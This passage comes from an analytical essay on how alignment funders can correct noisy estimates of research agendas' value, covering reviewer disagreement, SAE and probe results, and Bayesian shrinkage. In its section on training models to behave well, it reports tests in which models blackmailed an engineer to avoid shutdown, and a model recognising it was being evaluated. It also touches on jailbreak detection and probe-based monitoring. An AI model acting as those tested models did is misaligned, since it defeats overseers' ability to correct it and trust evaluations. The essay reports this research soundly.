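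Grant reviewers may agree even less. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Two reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than their scores for different applications. But all 25 had eventually won funding, so they were probably close in quality. Reviewers would find it easier to tell a strong application from a hopeless one. Alignment funders face both tasks, because they have to reject hundreds of weak proposals and then choose among the good ones.

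Agreement between reviewers doesn't show that they are right. Cortes and Lawrence found that, among the papers accepted in 2014, higher review scores didn't predict more citations over the following years. Citations are a poor measure of value, but they were independent of the reviewers' opinions.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) ran a more direct test in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*. In earlier work, expert reviewers had rated research ideas written by a language model as more novel than ideas written by human experts. In the new study, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, and other experts reviewed the resulting papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores fell much further for the language model's ideas than for the human ideas, and on many measures the human ideas ended up scoring higher.

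A larger panel wouldn't have prevented this, because the reviewers as a group overrated one kind of idea, whose weaknesses became visible only when somebody tried it. Researchers could test these language-processing ideas in a few months, whereas many alignment agendas depend on AI systems that don't exist yet.

### Errors that evaluators share

An evaluator's error has a part that other evaluators share and a part that is the evaluator's own. The shared part might come from reading the same papers or making the same optimistic assumption. On a logarithmic scale, if the shared part has standard deviation *s* and the individual part has standard deviation *i*, the average of *n* estimates has an error with standard deviation

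√(*s*² + *i*²/*n*)

Adding evaluators shrinks only the second term. Suppose each evaluator has an error factor of 10, and the two terms contribute equally, with a factor of about 5 each. Estimates from ten evaluators will then typically differ by a factor of 5, and their average will typically be off by a factor of 5.5. A funder who treats the differences between evaluators as the whole error will conclude that the average is typically off by a factor of only 1.7. Asking a hundred evaluators would lower the actual error factor only to 5.1.

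Disagreement therefore sets a rough lower limit on the error. Discussion can hide some of that disagreement without reducing the error. The estimates in Sempere's group improved if the best-informed person persuaded the others, but if the most confident person did, five people adopted that person's mistakes. A funder should collect estimates before the evaluators talk, so that it can at least see how much they disagreed.

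An error that affects every agenda equally, such as an inflated figure for the number of lives at stake, leaves their order unchanged. But if every evaluator overrates one agenda fivefold, that agenda moves up the ranking, and its position looks reliable because the evaluators agree.

A funder could get very different forecasts of AI risk depending on whom they ask. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked participants how likely humanity was to go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave figures from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. Half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, which corresponds to a spread factor of about 2.6.

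In an earlier forecasting tournament, specialists and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good forecasting records) estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Seven people answered zero. Among the rest, the middle 90% of answers ran from about one in a million to 37%, a spread factor of about 50. Extinction is a narrower outcome than loss of power, so the two sets of forecasts aren't directly comparable. But the people at the summit had mostly chosen careers in reducing these risks, and a funder who consulted only them would see much less disagreement than exists.

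A participant in the discussion of the summit survey raised this objection. The organisers had invited people who shared many beliefs and had recommended memos to them. Some of the memos called for more work on the danger of humans using AI to seize power, and 73% of respondents then favoured putting more resources into that work. An organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading the memos, and that they had often thought about the question for a long time.

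The survey also shows how a forecast can change a ranking. People who expected AI capable of doing nearly all jobs by 2032 leaned toward spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned toward spending less. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* similarly found that reducing existential risk has astronomical value only under a few assumptions about the long-term future. If a calculation counts only the next few generations, Rethink Priorities estimates that such work is probably at most ten times as cost-effective as global health.

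The organisation's newer model, which has guided a donation fund since May 2026, makes this choice explicit. It evaluates funds rather than individual alignment agendas, under 14 combinations of moral and empirical views. In a reply to a reader, Rethink Priorities confirmed that giving any meaningful weight to effects more than 500 years away greatly increases the scores of funds that work on catastrophic risks. Averaging over the combinations prevents any single assumption from determining the scores, but they still depend on how much weight the organisation gives each combination.

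### Forecasts that were too low

Selection inflates the estimates at the top of a ranking, but the forecasts behind an estimate can also be too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey respondents' predictions with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

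Another forecaster's predictions for 2025 erred in both directions. They were somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue.

The Cybench forecast was the median of many people's answers, but most of them made the same error, so taking the median didn't remove it. Errors about the pace of progress also affect agendas differently. If powerful AI arrives sooner than evaluators assumed, the danger that an agenda addresses may be more urgent, which raises M. But an agenda that needs fifteen years of theoretical work has less time to succeed, which lowers S, unless AI systems speed up the research. So a funder can't correct for underestimated progress by multiplying every agenda's estimate by the same number.

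### A working error factor

The table shows the error or disagreement that each comparison implies.

| Evidence | Implied factor | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's five reviewed grants | 2.4 | Inputs that GiveWell didn't recheck |
| GovAI model, using Sempere's ranges | 6 | Mistakes in the structure of the model |
| One researcher using two methods | 2.7 to 11, if a tenth to a half of pairs were over tenfold apart | Mistakes common to both methods |
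| Five researchers after discussion, one grant | 2.4 | Everything they agreed on |
| Two views of a topic's relevance in the CAIS models | At least 32 for one of them, in the widest case | How likely each view is |
| Risk forecasts at the 2026 summit | 2.6 | Views of people who weren't invited |
| Risk forecasts in the earlier tournament | 50 | Answers of zero |
| Conference committees | Nearly as large as the spread of true values | Mistakes common to both committees |
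| Ratings by 53 experts | No conversion possible | |

Together, these allow a rough guess at the error factor for alignment agendas, though none of them measures it. The ranges in the GovAI model give a factor of 6. Suppose that mistakes in the structure of such a model, and shared assumptions that its author didn't question, add an independent factor of 5. The combined factor is then about 11.

Part of that error would affect every agenda. A funder comparing agendas can leave out the chance of human-level AI before 2030 if it is the same for all of them, but this lowers the error factor only to about 9. An error factor of 10 is therefore a reasonable starting point for a quick estimate of an agenda's value. The factor could plausibly be as low as 5 for an agenda with near-term results to check, or 30 or more for one whose relevance experts dispute.

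Funders could improve on this guess with fairly little work. Sempere's experiment took 20 to 40 hours in total, or about 3 to 5 hours per grant by Sempere's estimate. At that rate, a panel could estimate seventy agendas in 180 to 340 hours. If two panels with different backgrounds separately estimated value per dollar, comparing their results would show how much a ranking depends on who the evaluators are. The comparison wouldn't reveal errors that both panels made.

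## What happened when promising alignment agendas were tested

Only testing the research itself reveals errors that all evaluators share. Researchers have tested a few alignment agendas, but nobody has used the results to recalculate a funder's estimate, as GiveWell did in global health. The best-documented case is the sparse autoencoder, a tool for reading a model's internal activity, which did worse than its supporters had hoped. Linear probes, a much simpler way to read that activity, did better than expected. Attempts to train models to behave well have had mixed results.

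### What people hoped for from sparse autoencoders

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Researchers want to know what the numbers mean, but a single number often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model stores more concepts than it has numbers, so the concepts overlap.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small neural network designed to separate them. It converts the activations into a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero, then rebuilds the original activations from the few non-zero entries. Its training penalises both rebuilding errors and non-zero entries. Each entry is called a *feature*, and ideally it responds to one recognisable concept, such as baseball. Researchers can also push the model's text toward that concept by setting the feature to a high value while the model is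 writing, which is called *steering*.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote of a "tantalizing possibility" that researchers could understand how AI systems work inside before they become overwhelmingly powerful. He was writing about interpretability in general, but SAEs were its most popular method. *Anthropic announces interpretability advances*, a forum post from May 2024, proposed watching for features related to bioweapons and using features to control a model's behaviour. Some researchers hoped for a complete list of a model's concepts that they could search for dangerous ones. At one point, the two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team were to scale SAEs to larger models and to study how they work.

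### Tests against simpler methods

In March 2025 the same team published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were a real advance, they should already help with some practical task. The team chose the task of detecting harmful user requests, including those disguised by *jailbreaks*, wordings that trick a model into complying.

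The simpler method was a *linear probe*, which takes a weighted sum of all the activations, using weights learned from labelled examples. The SAE probe could use only one or a few features. The team expected linear probes to do better on familiar kinds of prompt, but thought SAE probes might do better on unfamiliar ones. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples.

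The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, some with new jailbreaks. Given one harmful and one harmless prompt from the new set, the linear probe scored the harmful one higher about 99.9% of the time. No single SAE feature matched it. Probes using five or more SAE features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but did worse than the linear probe on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Retraining the SAEs on chat conversations improved the SAE probes, but they still did worse than the linear probe.

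SAEs did help find mistakes in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed such clues before the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probes too.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested SAE probes on many more datasets. According to the DeepMind team's summary, SAEs rarely outperformed other methods, and did so mainly when many labels were wrong and possibly when data were scarce. Simpler methods could also find mistakes in the data. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative. Weak comparisons had made SAEs look better than they were.

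The two studies aren't fully independent, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. A group at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse of biology, though the DeepMind team suspects that a better kind of probe would remove that advantage.

Steering gave similar results. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu and colleagues gave a model ordinary instructions, such as to write a poem, while trying to make it mention a chosen concept. Another model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero, so a method could fail by steering too weakly to introduce the concept or so strongly that the text became incoherent. Several simple methods outscored SAEs, and telling the model in the prompt to include the concept worked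 best.

### How researchers responded

The DeepMind team decided to put less effort into SAEs, partly because of the harmful-request test. SAEs had also failed to beat simpler methods at steering and at removing knowledge from models, and their few successes seemed narrow. The team thought that if SAEs were as useful as people had hoped, good uses should have been easier to find. It still expected SAEs to help researchers investigate puzzling behaviour, but thought the field had "somewhat over-invested" in them. This was a judgement about the value of further investment rather than the value of SAE research as a whole.

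By December 2025 the team had gone further and moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It now picks problems that it thinks matter for making advanced AI go well, and measures progress on smaller tasks that stand in for them.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that the probe test was a poor test of SAEs, because even an SAE that perfectly separated a model's concepts might not produce better probes than a method that uses all the activations. He thought a fairer test would let people read the features and decide which ones a probe should use. The DeepMind team partly agreed, writing that it had become less sure that even an ideal SAE should produce better probes.

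Marks also thought some of the failures should count against interpretability in general rather than against SAEs. In an earlier project, Marks and colleagues had used SAE features to stop a biography classifier from relying on gender. Someone later showed that deleting gendered words worked well. Marks concluded that the task was easier than it had seemed, but still expected interpretability to help when researchers know what a model should ignore but can't collect the data to train it to do so.

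The disagreement was partly about what interpretability is for. Marks attributed only about 35% of its expected value to discovering problems that nobody anticipated, and suspected that some on the DeepMind team attributed nearly all of it to that. Two funders with these views could accept every result and still value the agenda very differently, because detecting harmful requests tests neither use.

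### What later work recovered

Some of the original failure came from how researchers had used SAEs. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) returned to AxBench with better-chosen features. AxBench had relied on existing feature labels, but Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the tags that people had attached to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They discarded features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, kept the 50 best matches and tuned the steering strength separately for each.

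With these changes, SAEs came close to LoRA, a standard way to retrain a model with little compute, but remained behind prompting. The researchers kept features that looked easy to steer with, so the result shows what good features can do rather than typical ones. They also point out that prompting has an advantage on this test because developers train models to follow instructions.

Other results have been less favourable. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has questioned whether SAEs are needed at all. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that Goodfire found a model's ordinary neurons easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. Removing the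 weakest 92% of their activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

Anthropic still uses SAEs. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them "a valuable tool" and introduces a new version that averages over a whole turn of a conversation. The company has also developed a method called NLA, which describes a model's activations in ordinary language. In one test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Anthropic reports that agents with NLAs were better at finding the cause than agents with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. In an earlier version of this exercise, Marks had found that searching the training data was a good alternative to SAEs, so not needing the data is an advantage.

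A funder who judged SAE research only by its 2025 scores would have undervalued it if it helped to produce NLAs. If NLAs would have appeared anyway, the scores were a better guide. The same problem arises with any agenda that mainly produces knowledge other researchers use.

### Training models to behave well

Developers also try to make models safe by training them on examples of good behaviour, but a model may learn to behave well only in situations like those examples. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using tests in which a model acting as an agent could achieve its goal by doing something wrong. In one test, the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. Without extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three such tests.

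The team first trained the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI resisted the temptation. They then rewrote the examples so that the AI also reasoned about its values. Later, they tried examples in which a user, rather than the AI, faced the ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
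| AI resists a similar temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| AI advises a user facing a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

(A token is a word or part of a word.)

Training on similar dilemmas made the models look much safer than they were. On a separate automated audit covering a wider range of situations, these models did no better than before. The model trained on advice did improve, despite seeing about 1/28 as much text as the model trained on the largest set of dilemmas.

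The quality of the advice mattered. The team had Claude rewrite each answer to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of 1%. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories resembled the test.

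Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their examples, so the best score on the original tests may be partly due to luck. The audit is better evidence because it covered situations unlike the training examples. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training rewarded cheating, and may work less well on more capable models.

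Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, since a few methods can generalize well even if most don't. But a funder who had read only *Teaching Claude Why* might have expected more from the next attempt.

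Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) reported more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents develop training methods for ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained on, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. All ten problems already had public benchmarks, so the agents could measure their progress, which isn't possible for many of the problems that alignment researchers worry about most.

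An experiment showing that a training method fails outside its training examples can make further research on the same question more valuable to a funder. The result lowers the estimated value of the method, but it also makes the underlying problem look more serious, which raises the value of research into why training fails to generalise. In the formula for the value of an extra dollar, the first effect lowers S and the second raises M.

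Interpretability may have gained in a similar way. Lindsey explains that Anthropic's team has moved from trying to fully reverse-engineer models to work that should help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less from reading their output. The team needs better ways to look inside the models, even though its original plan for doing so has lost priority.

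### Where results exceeded expectations

The DeepMind team had expected harmful intent to be hard to detect, and was surprised by how well linear probes, a simple method, did in its test. It concluded that developers could already use them to monitor their models cheaply. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

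Using a model's activations to monitor it is a separate agenda. Shallow Review's *Monitoring concepts* lists work on detecting persuasion and deception and on making safety filters cheaper. So the experiment that lowered expectations for SAEs raised them for monitoring. Whether it was good or bad news for interpretability depends on whether probes count as interpretability. Marks doesn't count a probe if researchers use it only to classify things and never examine what it has learned.

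The evidence for probes has limits too. The team reported its expectations together with the results, so nobody can compare them with an earlier forecast. The near-perfect score came from one model and a few kinds of jailbreak. The probes also looked for harmful intentions in users rather than in the model. Detecting a model's deception is probably harder, because it requires reliable examples of a model deceiving someone.

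Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a more famous candidate. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers like the ones they prefer. According to Kutasov and colleagues, training of this kind on ordinary conversations was enough to align models used mainly for chat. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned", though other training methods also contributed.

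RLHF therefore did more good than someone who expected it to fail on chatbots would have predicted. But critics have mostly worried that it rewards answers that look good to people, whether or not they are good. Success in ordinary conversation, where people can judge most answers, is weak evidence about that problem. The same training was not enough when models began to use tools and act on their own, so Anthropic's team started looking for better methods. evhub remains very worried about future models.

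### Why a test score isn't the value of an agenda

A benchmark measures how well one version of a method does one task. An agenda's value also depends on what later versions will do, what else researchers learn, whether anyone adopts the results and how much harm they prevent. Benchmark scores are most informative about the chance of success, S, but they can be misleading about that too.

Suppose a funder attributes 10% of the value of SAE research to detecting harmful requests. If SAEs turn out to be useless for this, the funder should lower its estimate of the agenda's value by at least 10%, and by more if the failure suggests that SAEs don't find a model's real concepts, since that would cast doubt on their other uses. The test score alone isn't enough to determine how much more, because the model may have lacked the concept or the SAE may have failed to find it. In the DeepMind test,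 some useful information disappeared when the SAE rebuilt the activations, so the SAE caused at least part of the failure.

High scores are no easier to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on one of Anthropic's evaluations, but Lindsey's team found that the model could tell it was being evaluated, according to *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the DeepMind team's new approach. Anthropic had also trained Sonnet 4.5 and one other model on dilemmas like those in its blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate on that test was close to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* asks how researchers would notice that a task has stopped tracking the goal it stands for. They could use a separate test that nobody has trained on, as long as the model doesn't recognise it as a test.

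A funder can't use these cases to work out how far to shrink its estimates, because there are only a few of them and they weren't chosen at random. Researchers tested SAEs thoroughly because the method had attracted so much enthusiasm and money, which makes disappointment more likely. The results on training come mostly from Anthropic, which developed the methods it was testing.

The test results are also in the wrong units for calculating a correction factor. Nobody published an estimate of the value of SAE research per dollar before the tests, so there is no earlier figure to compare with a later one. We can't use changes in test scores instead, because a funder could get almost any correction factor by choosing the test. The largest set of dilemmas reduced misbehaviour about twentyfold on the blackmail test and its two companions, but made no difference on the separate audit.

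Some agendas have not been tested this way. The learning-theoretic agenda, which three people work on, has no benchmark on which a simpler method could beat it, and an agenda that nobody funded has no results at all. If one of these would have done much better than funders expected, the published record wouldn't show it.

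## Adjusting each estimate by Bayesian shrinkage

A funder can calculate how far to lower a new estimate of an agenda's value even if it has no record of how much earlier alignment estimates fell. The two main inputs are the spread of true values across agendas and the size of the errors in the estimates. The larger the errors are relative to the spread, the closer the funder should stay to what it believed before seeing the estimate.

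### Why a rough estimate should count for less

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, made this case to donors in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He argued against people who multiply a chain of guesses, admit the result is very rough, and use it anyway because it is as likely to be too low as too high. People who reason like this have no grounds for preferring a solid estimate to a wild guess. If they could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but guessed wildly that $1,000 for medical research would save two lives, they would have to let the child drown and fund the research.

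A restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is a safer choice than one with three reviews averaging 5. The rating site BeerAdvocate accounted for this by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each with the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, while a beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

Choosing ten imaginary reviews was a judgement call, and the number affected the ranking. Karnofsky believed that BeerAdvocate had once added more, and that when it cut the number, little-known beers with high ratings overtook the mainstream beers that had dominated the list.

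### The formula

Estimates of cost-effectiveness don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky used the size of the error instead. Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics, which is simplest when the true values and the errors are both log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow bell curves.

Let S be the standard deviation of the natural logarithms of the true values, and let s be the same for the errors. (Earlier, S stood for a chance of success.) A spread factor of 10 gives S = ln 10, or 2.30, and an error factor of 2 gives s = ln 2, or 0.69. Let E be the estimate, measured in multiples of the prior median, so that a typical agenda has a value of 1 and a logarithm of 0.

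The true value has to be plausible given both the prior and the estimate. If its logarithm is t, it lies t/S standard deviations from the prior median and (ln E − t)/s standard deviations from the estimate. With bell curves, the most probable t is the one that minimises the sum of the squares:

t²/S² + (ln E − t)²/s²

The minimum is at t = k × ln E, where

k = S²/(S² + s²)

The *retention weight* k is the fraction of the estimate's distance from the prior that remains after shrinkage. If the errors are as large as the spread (s = S), k is one half, as it was for the funder who expected 0.01 DALYs per dollar, received an estimate of 1 and settled on 0.1. If s is twice S, k falls to one fifth.

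The remaining uncertainty about t is also a bell curve, with variance k × s². Converting back from logarithms gives

posterior median = E^k

posterior mean = E^k × exp(k s²/2)

The mean is higher than the median because an estimate that is ten times too low has a larger error, in absolute terms, than one that is ten times too high. A funder who wants to do the most good in expectation should rank agendas by the mean. If the prior median is m instead of 1, and E is in the same units as m, the posterior median is m^(1−k) × E^k, and the mean is still exp(k s²/2) times the median.

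The formula also raises estimates that fall below the prior median. If k is one half, an agenda estimated at a tenth of the prior median has a posterior median of about a third of the prior median.

Karnofsky's own illustration used a linear scale, on which a larger claim can give a lower posterior. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that an action has a value of X, with an error whose standard deviation is also X. The posterior mean is X/(X² + 1), which is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and 0.01 for a claim of 100. Karnofsky thought this was the right response to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens unimaginable harm unless you hand over some money. On a logarithmic scale with a fixed error factor, a higher estimate gives a higher posterior, although that can change if errors have heavy tails.

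### Three invented agendas

Suppose a funder estimates what three agendas achieve per dollar, as multiples of what a typical agenda achieves. The estimate for agenda A is 6 with an error factor of 2, for agenda B it is 100 with an error factor of 10, and for agenda C it is 20 with an error factor of 3.16 (half a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale). Real alignment estimates are probably noisier than those for A and C, but the contrast makes the effect of shrinkage easy to see. Ranked by raw estimate, the order is B, C, A.

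The funder believes the true values of agendas have a spread factor of 3.16, so S² is 1.33. For agenda B, s² is 5.30, so k is 1.33/(1.33 + 5.30), or 0.2. The posterior median is 100^0.2, or 2.5. Multiplying by exp(0.2 × 5.30/2), or 1.7, gives a posterior mean of 4.3.

| Agenda | Estimate | Error factor | k | Posterior median | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 0.73 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
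| B | 100 | 10 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| C | 20 | 3.16 | 0.50 | 4.5 | 6.2 |

The order is now C, A, B. B's raw estimate was almost 17 times A's, but after shrinkage A is slightly ahead.

Now suppose the funder thinks that agendas differ more, with a spread factor of 10. The estimates and their errors stay the same.

| Agenda | k | Posterior median | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
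| B | 0.50 | 10 | 38 |
| C | 0.80 | 11 | 19 |

B again has the higher mean, but C has a slightly higher median. B's true value has about a 79% chance of being below 38, and B has slightly less than an even chance of being better than C. B still has the higher mean because its mean depends heavily on a small chance of an enormous value.

Under the wider prior, A is worse than the average agenda, because a few extremely valuable agendas raise the average to about 14. The estimate for A is reliable enough to show that A is better than most agendas but probably isn't one of those few. A funder would therefore expect more from an agenda it knew nothing about than from A.

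Some of B's gain comes from this rise in the average, which was only 1.9 under the narrower prior. If the funder widens the spread to 10 but lowers the prior median to keep the average at 1.9, B's posterior mean is 14, still slightly above C's 12.5.

With the prior median fixed at 1, agenda A has the highest posterior mean if the spread factor is below 2.1, C if it is between 2.1 and 5.2, and B if it is above 5.2. Spread factors from global health fall in all three ranges. 80,000 Hours' corrected figures imply about 1.7 to 3.6, while the uncorrected estimates give 5.4 in DCP3 and about 9 in DCP2. Funders who accept the same estimates for the agendas could therefore defend any of the three as the best, depending on the spread factor they choose.

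A similar dispute arose over titotal's simulation of existential threats, in which the top-ranked threat was typically far less likely than estimated. The commenter dan.pandori argued that the parameters fully explained this result, because the simulated errors varied much more than the true probabilities. titotal then reduced the errors and spread the true probabilities much further apart. The typical overestimate fell from a factor of tens of thousands to somewhat over a hundred.

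### Priors from a reference class

A funder can base its prior on a *reference class*, a group of similar options whose values it knows something about. Karnofsky pointed out that the right comparison for a deworming charity might be the average deworming charity, the average health charity, the average charity of any kind or the average attempt to do good. Nobody has measured any of these averages.

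David Barry, a commenter on Karnofsky's post, showed that the assumed spread matters a lot here too. He took DCP2's estimate for treating schistosomiasis as roughly $100 per life saved and assumed that it described a charity in the top 5%. A typical charity would then save a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities differ by a factor of 10,000, but for about $260 if they differ by a factor of 10. Barry suspected that how widely charities differ was the underlying disagreement between GiveWell and Giving What We Can, a group that recommended deworming charities largely based on DCP2.

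The reference class matters most when the estimate is noisy, because the weight on the prior median, 1 − k, increases with the noise. Under the narrower prior, a tenfold increase in the estimate for B raises its posterior only 1.6 times, while a tenfold increase in the prior median raises it 6.3 times. The choice of reference class for B therefore matters more to a funder than whether the evaluator's figure is 100 or 200. If B is a mathematical theory of agents, the funder could compare it with other alignment agendas, other theoretical work or young research fields in general, and each comparison might suggest a different median.

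### Priors from the estimates themselves

*Empirical Bayes* methods work out the prior from the estimates themselves, which avoids having to choose an outside reference class. On a logarithmic scale, the estimates have variance S² + s², so a funder who knows s can subtract s² from the observed variance to get S².

A more general method is Tweedie's formula, named after the statistician Maurice Tweedie. It gives the posterior mean of the logarithm of the true value as

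ln E + s² × (slope of ln f at ln E)

where f is the density of the estimates, a curve showing how common estimates of each size are. Near the top of a list, high estimates become rarer, so the slope is negative and the formula lowers the estimate. The reasoning is that more options lie just below a top estimate than just above it, so it probably belongs to a slightly worse option with a lucky error. If the estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the formula gives exactly k × ln E. It also works for other distributions of true values, without the funder having to specify them, as long as the errors follow a bell curve of known width.

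A few dozen agendas are too few for either method. Suppose the true spread factor is 3.16 and every estimate has an error factor of 10. The estimates will then have a spread factor of about 13. With 30 agendas, chance could easily lead the funder to calculate a true spread factor as high as 5.8, or to conclude that all the agendas are equally good. With 70 agendas, the result would typically fall between about 1.6 and 4.8, a range still too wide to tell whether A or C should win. Narrowing the range to 2.4–3.9 would take about 300 agendas. Tweedie's formula needs even more data because it depends on the slope at the top of the list, where there are only a handful of estimates.

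These ranges also assume that the funder knows the error factor. If the true error factor is 10 but the funder believes it is 8, the funder will calculate a spread factor of 4.6 instead of 3.16. If the funder believes it is 12, the calculated spread factor will be 2.0. The evidence on alignment estimates is compatible with error factors from 5 to 30, so the funder can't tell how much of the variation in its estimates is real.

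### Online experiments

Technology companies have the data that alignment funders lack. They run thousands of experiments that test product changes on some users, then launch the changes that seem to work best, which exposes them to the optimizer's curse. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) tested corrections on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated with new participants. They centred the prior on zero effect and estimated its width from past experiments.

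Ordinary shrinkage predicted the repeat results better than the raw estimates, lowering the average error by 12%, but it pulled the biggest winners too far toward zero. Mudd and colleagues' hybrid method widens the prior for an unusually large result, so the most extreme results hardly shrink. It lowered the average error by 21%. The hybrid suits data in which a few changes have very large true effects.

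According to Mudd and colleagues, a winner needs no further discount for having come first if the prior correctly describes the whole pool of options, because the posterior already accounts for the high estimate. In their simulations with a correct prior, the shrunken estimates of the winners were right on average. A further correction is needed if someone tests the same change several times and reports only the successes. Similarly, an alignment funder that has shrunk all its estimates needn't lower the top one again, unless the agenda's supporters made several calculations and submitted only the most favourable.

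### GiveWell's adjustment for deworming

GiveWell has applied shrinkage to a single study, a deworming trial in Kenya. Researchers followed up about 10, 15 and 20 years later and found that treated children went on to have incomes about 11% higher on average. GiveWell doubted that the true effect was so large. According to Cohen, in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, GiveWell's prior was an effect of about 1%, based on how deworming might plausibly raise income. After taking the trial into account, its best guess was 1.4%.

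GiveWell therefore multiplies the trial's result by 0.13. It calls this a *replicability adjustment*, meaning the share of the effect that would appear in a perfect repeat of the trial under the same conditions. The trial's result was about 10 percentage points above the prior, and GiveWell moved its estimate 0.4 points from the prior toward that result. The retention weight, which is the share of the distance GiveWell kept, was therefore only about 4%, not 13%.

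The prior depends on how deworming is assumed to raise income. A GiveWell analyst considered three mechanisms in *Deworming replicability adjustment (JS)* in 2018. If deworming raises income by making children heavier, the multiplier should be 4%, because trials find very little weight gain. The multiplier should be 14% if deworming works by improving cognition, and 16% if it works by keeping children in school longer. The analyst chose 16%, reasoning that only one of the mechanisms has to be real. Choosing weight gain instead would have made the income benefit a quarter as large.

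Cohen later applied the method to each follow-up survey separately, after the Happier Lives Institute argued that the benefit faded with time. The measured effects on the logarithm of income were 0.234, 0.185 and 0.066. Multiplying them by 7%, 8% and 19% gave adjusted effects of about 1.6%, 1.5% and 1.3%. The first effect was three and a half times as large as the last before shrinkage, but only about a fifth larger afterward. Cohen gave this version half the weight, which lowered the total benefit by 10%.

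The multipliers differ because an estimate far above the prior shrinks by a larger factor. A funder can't get the same effect by applying a standard discount to every estimate, such as cutting each to a tenth, and Karnofsky warned against standard discounts in 2011. Under the narrower prior, the posterior mean for invented agenda B is 4% of its estimate, while the posterior mean for A is 74%.

titotal asks how far evaluators should cut an estimate with no trial behind it, if GiveWell cuts a trial result by a factor of about eight, and reports finding no existential-risk evaluators who make such a correction. The answer depends on the prior as well as the evidence. GiveWell's cut was so large because the trial's result was about ten times what it had expected. An alignment estimate close to the prior would need little adjustment even if it were pure guesswork.

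### Lewis's correlation method

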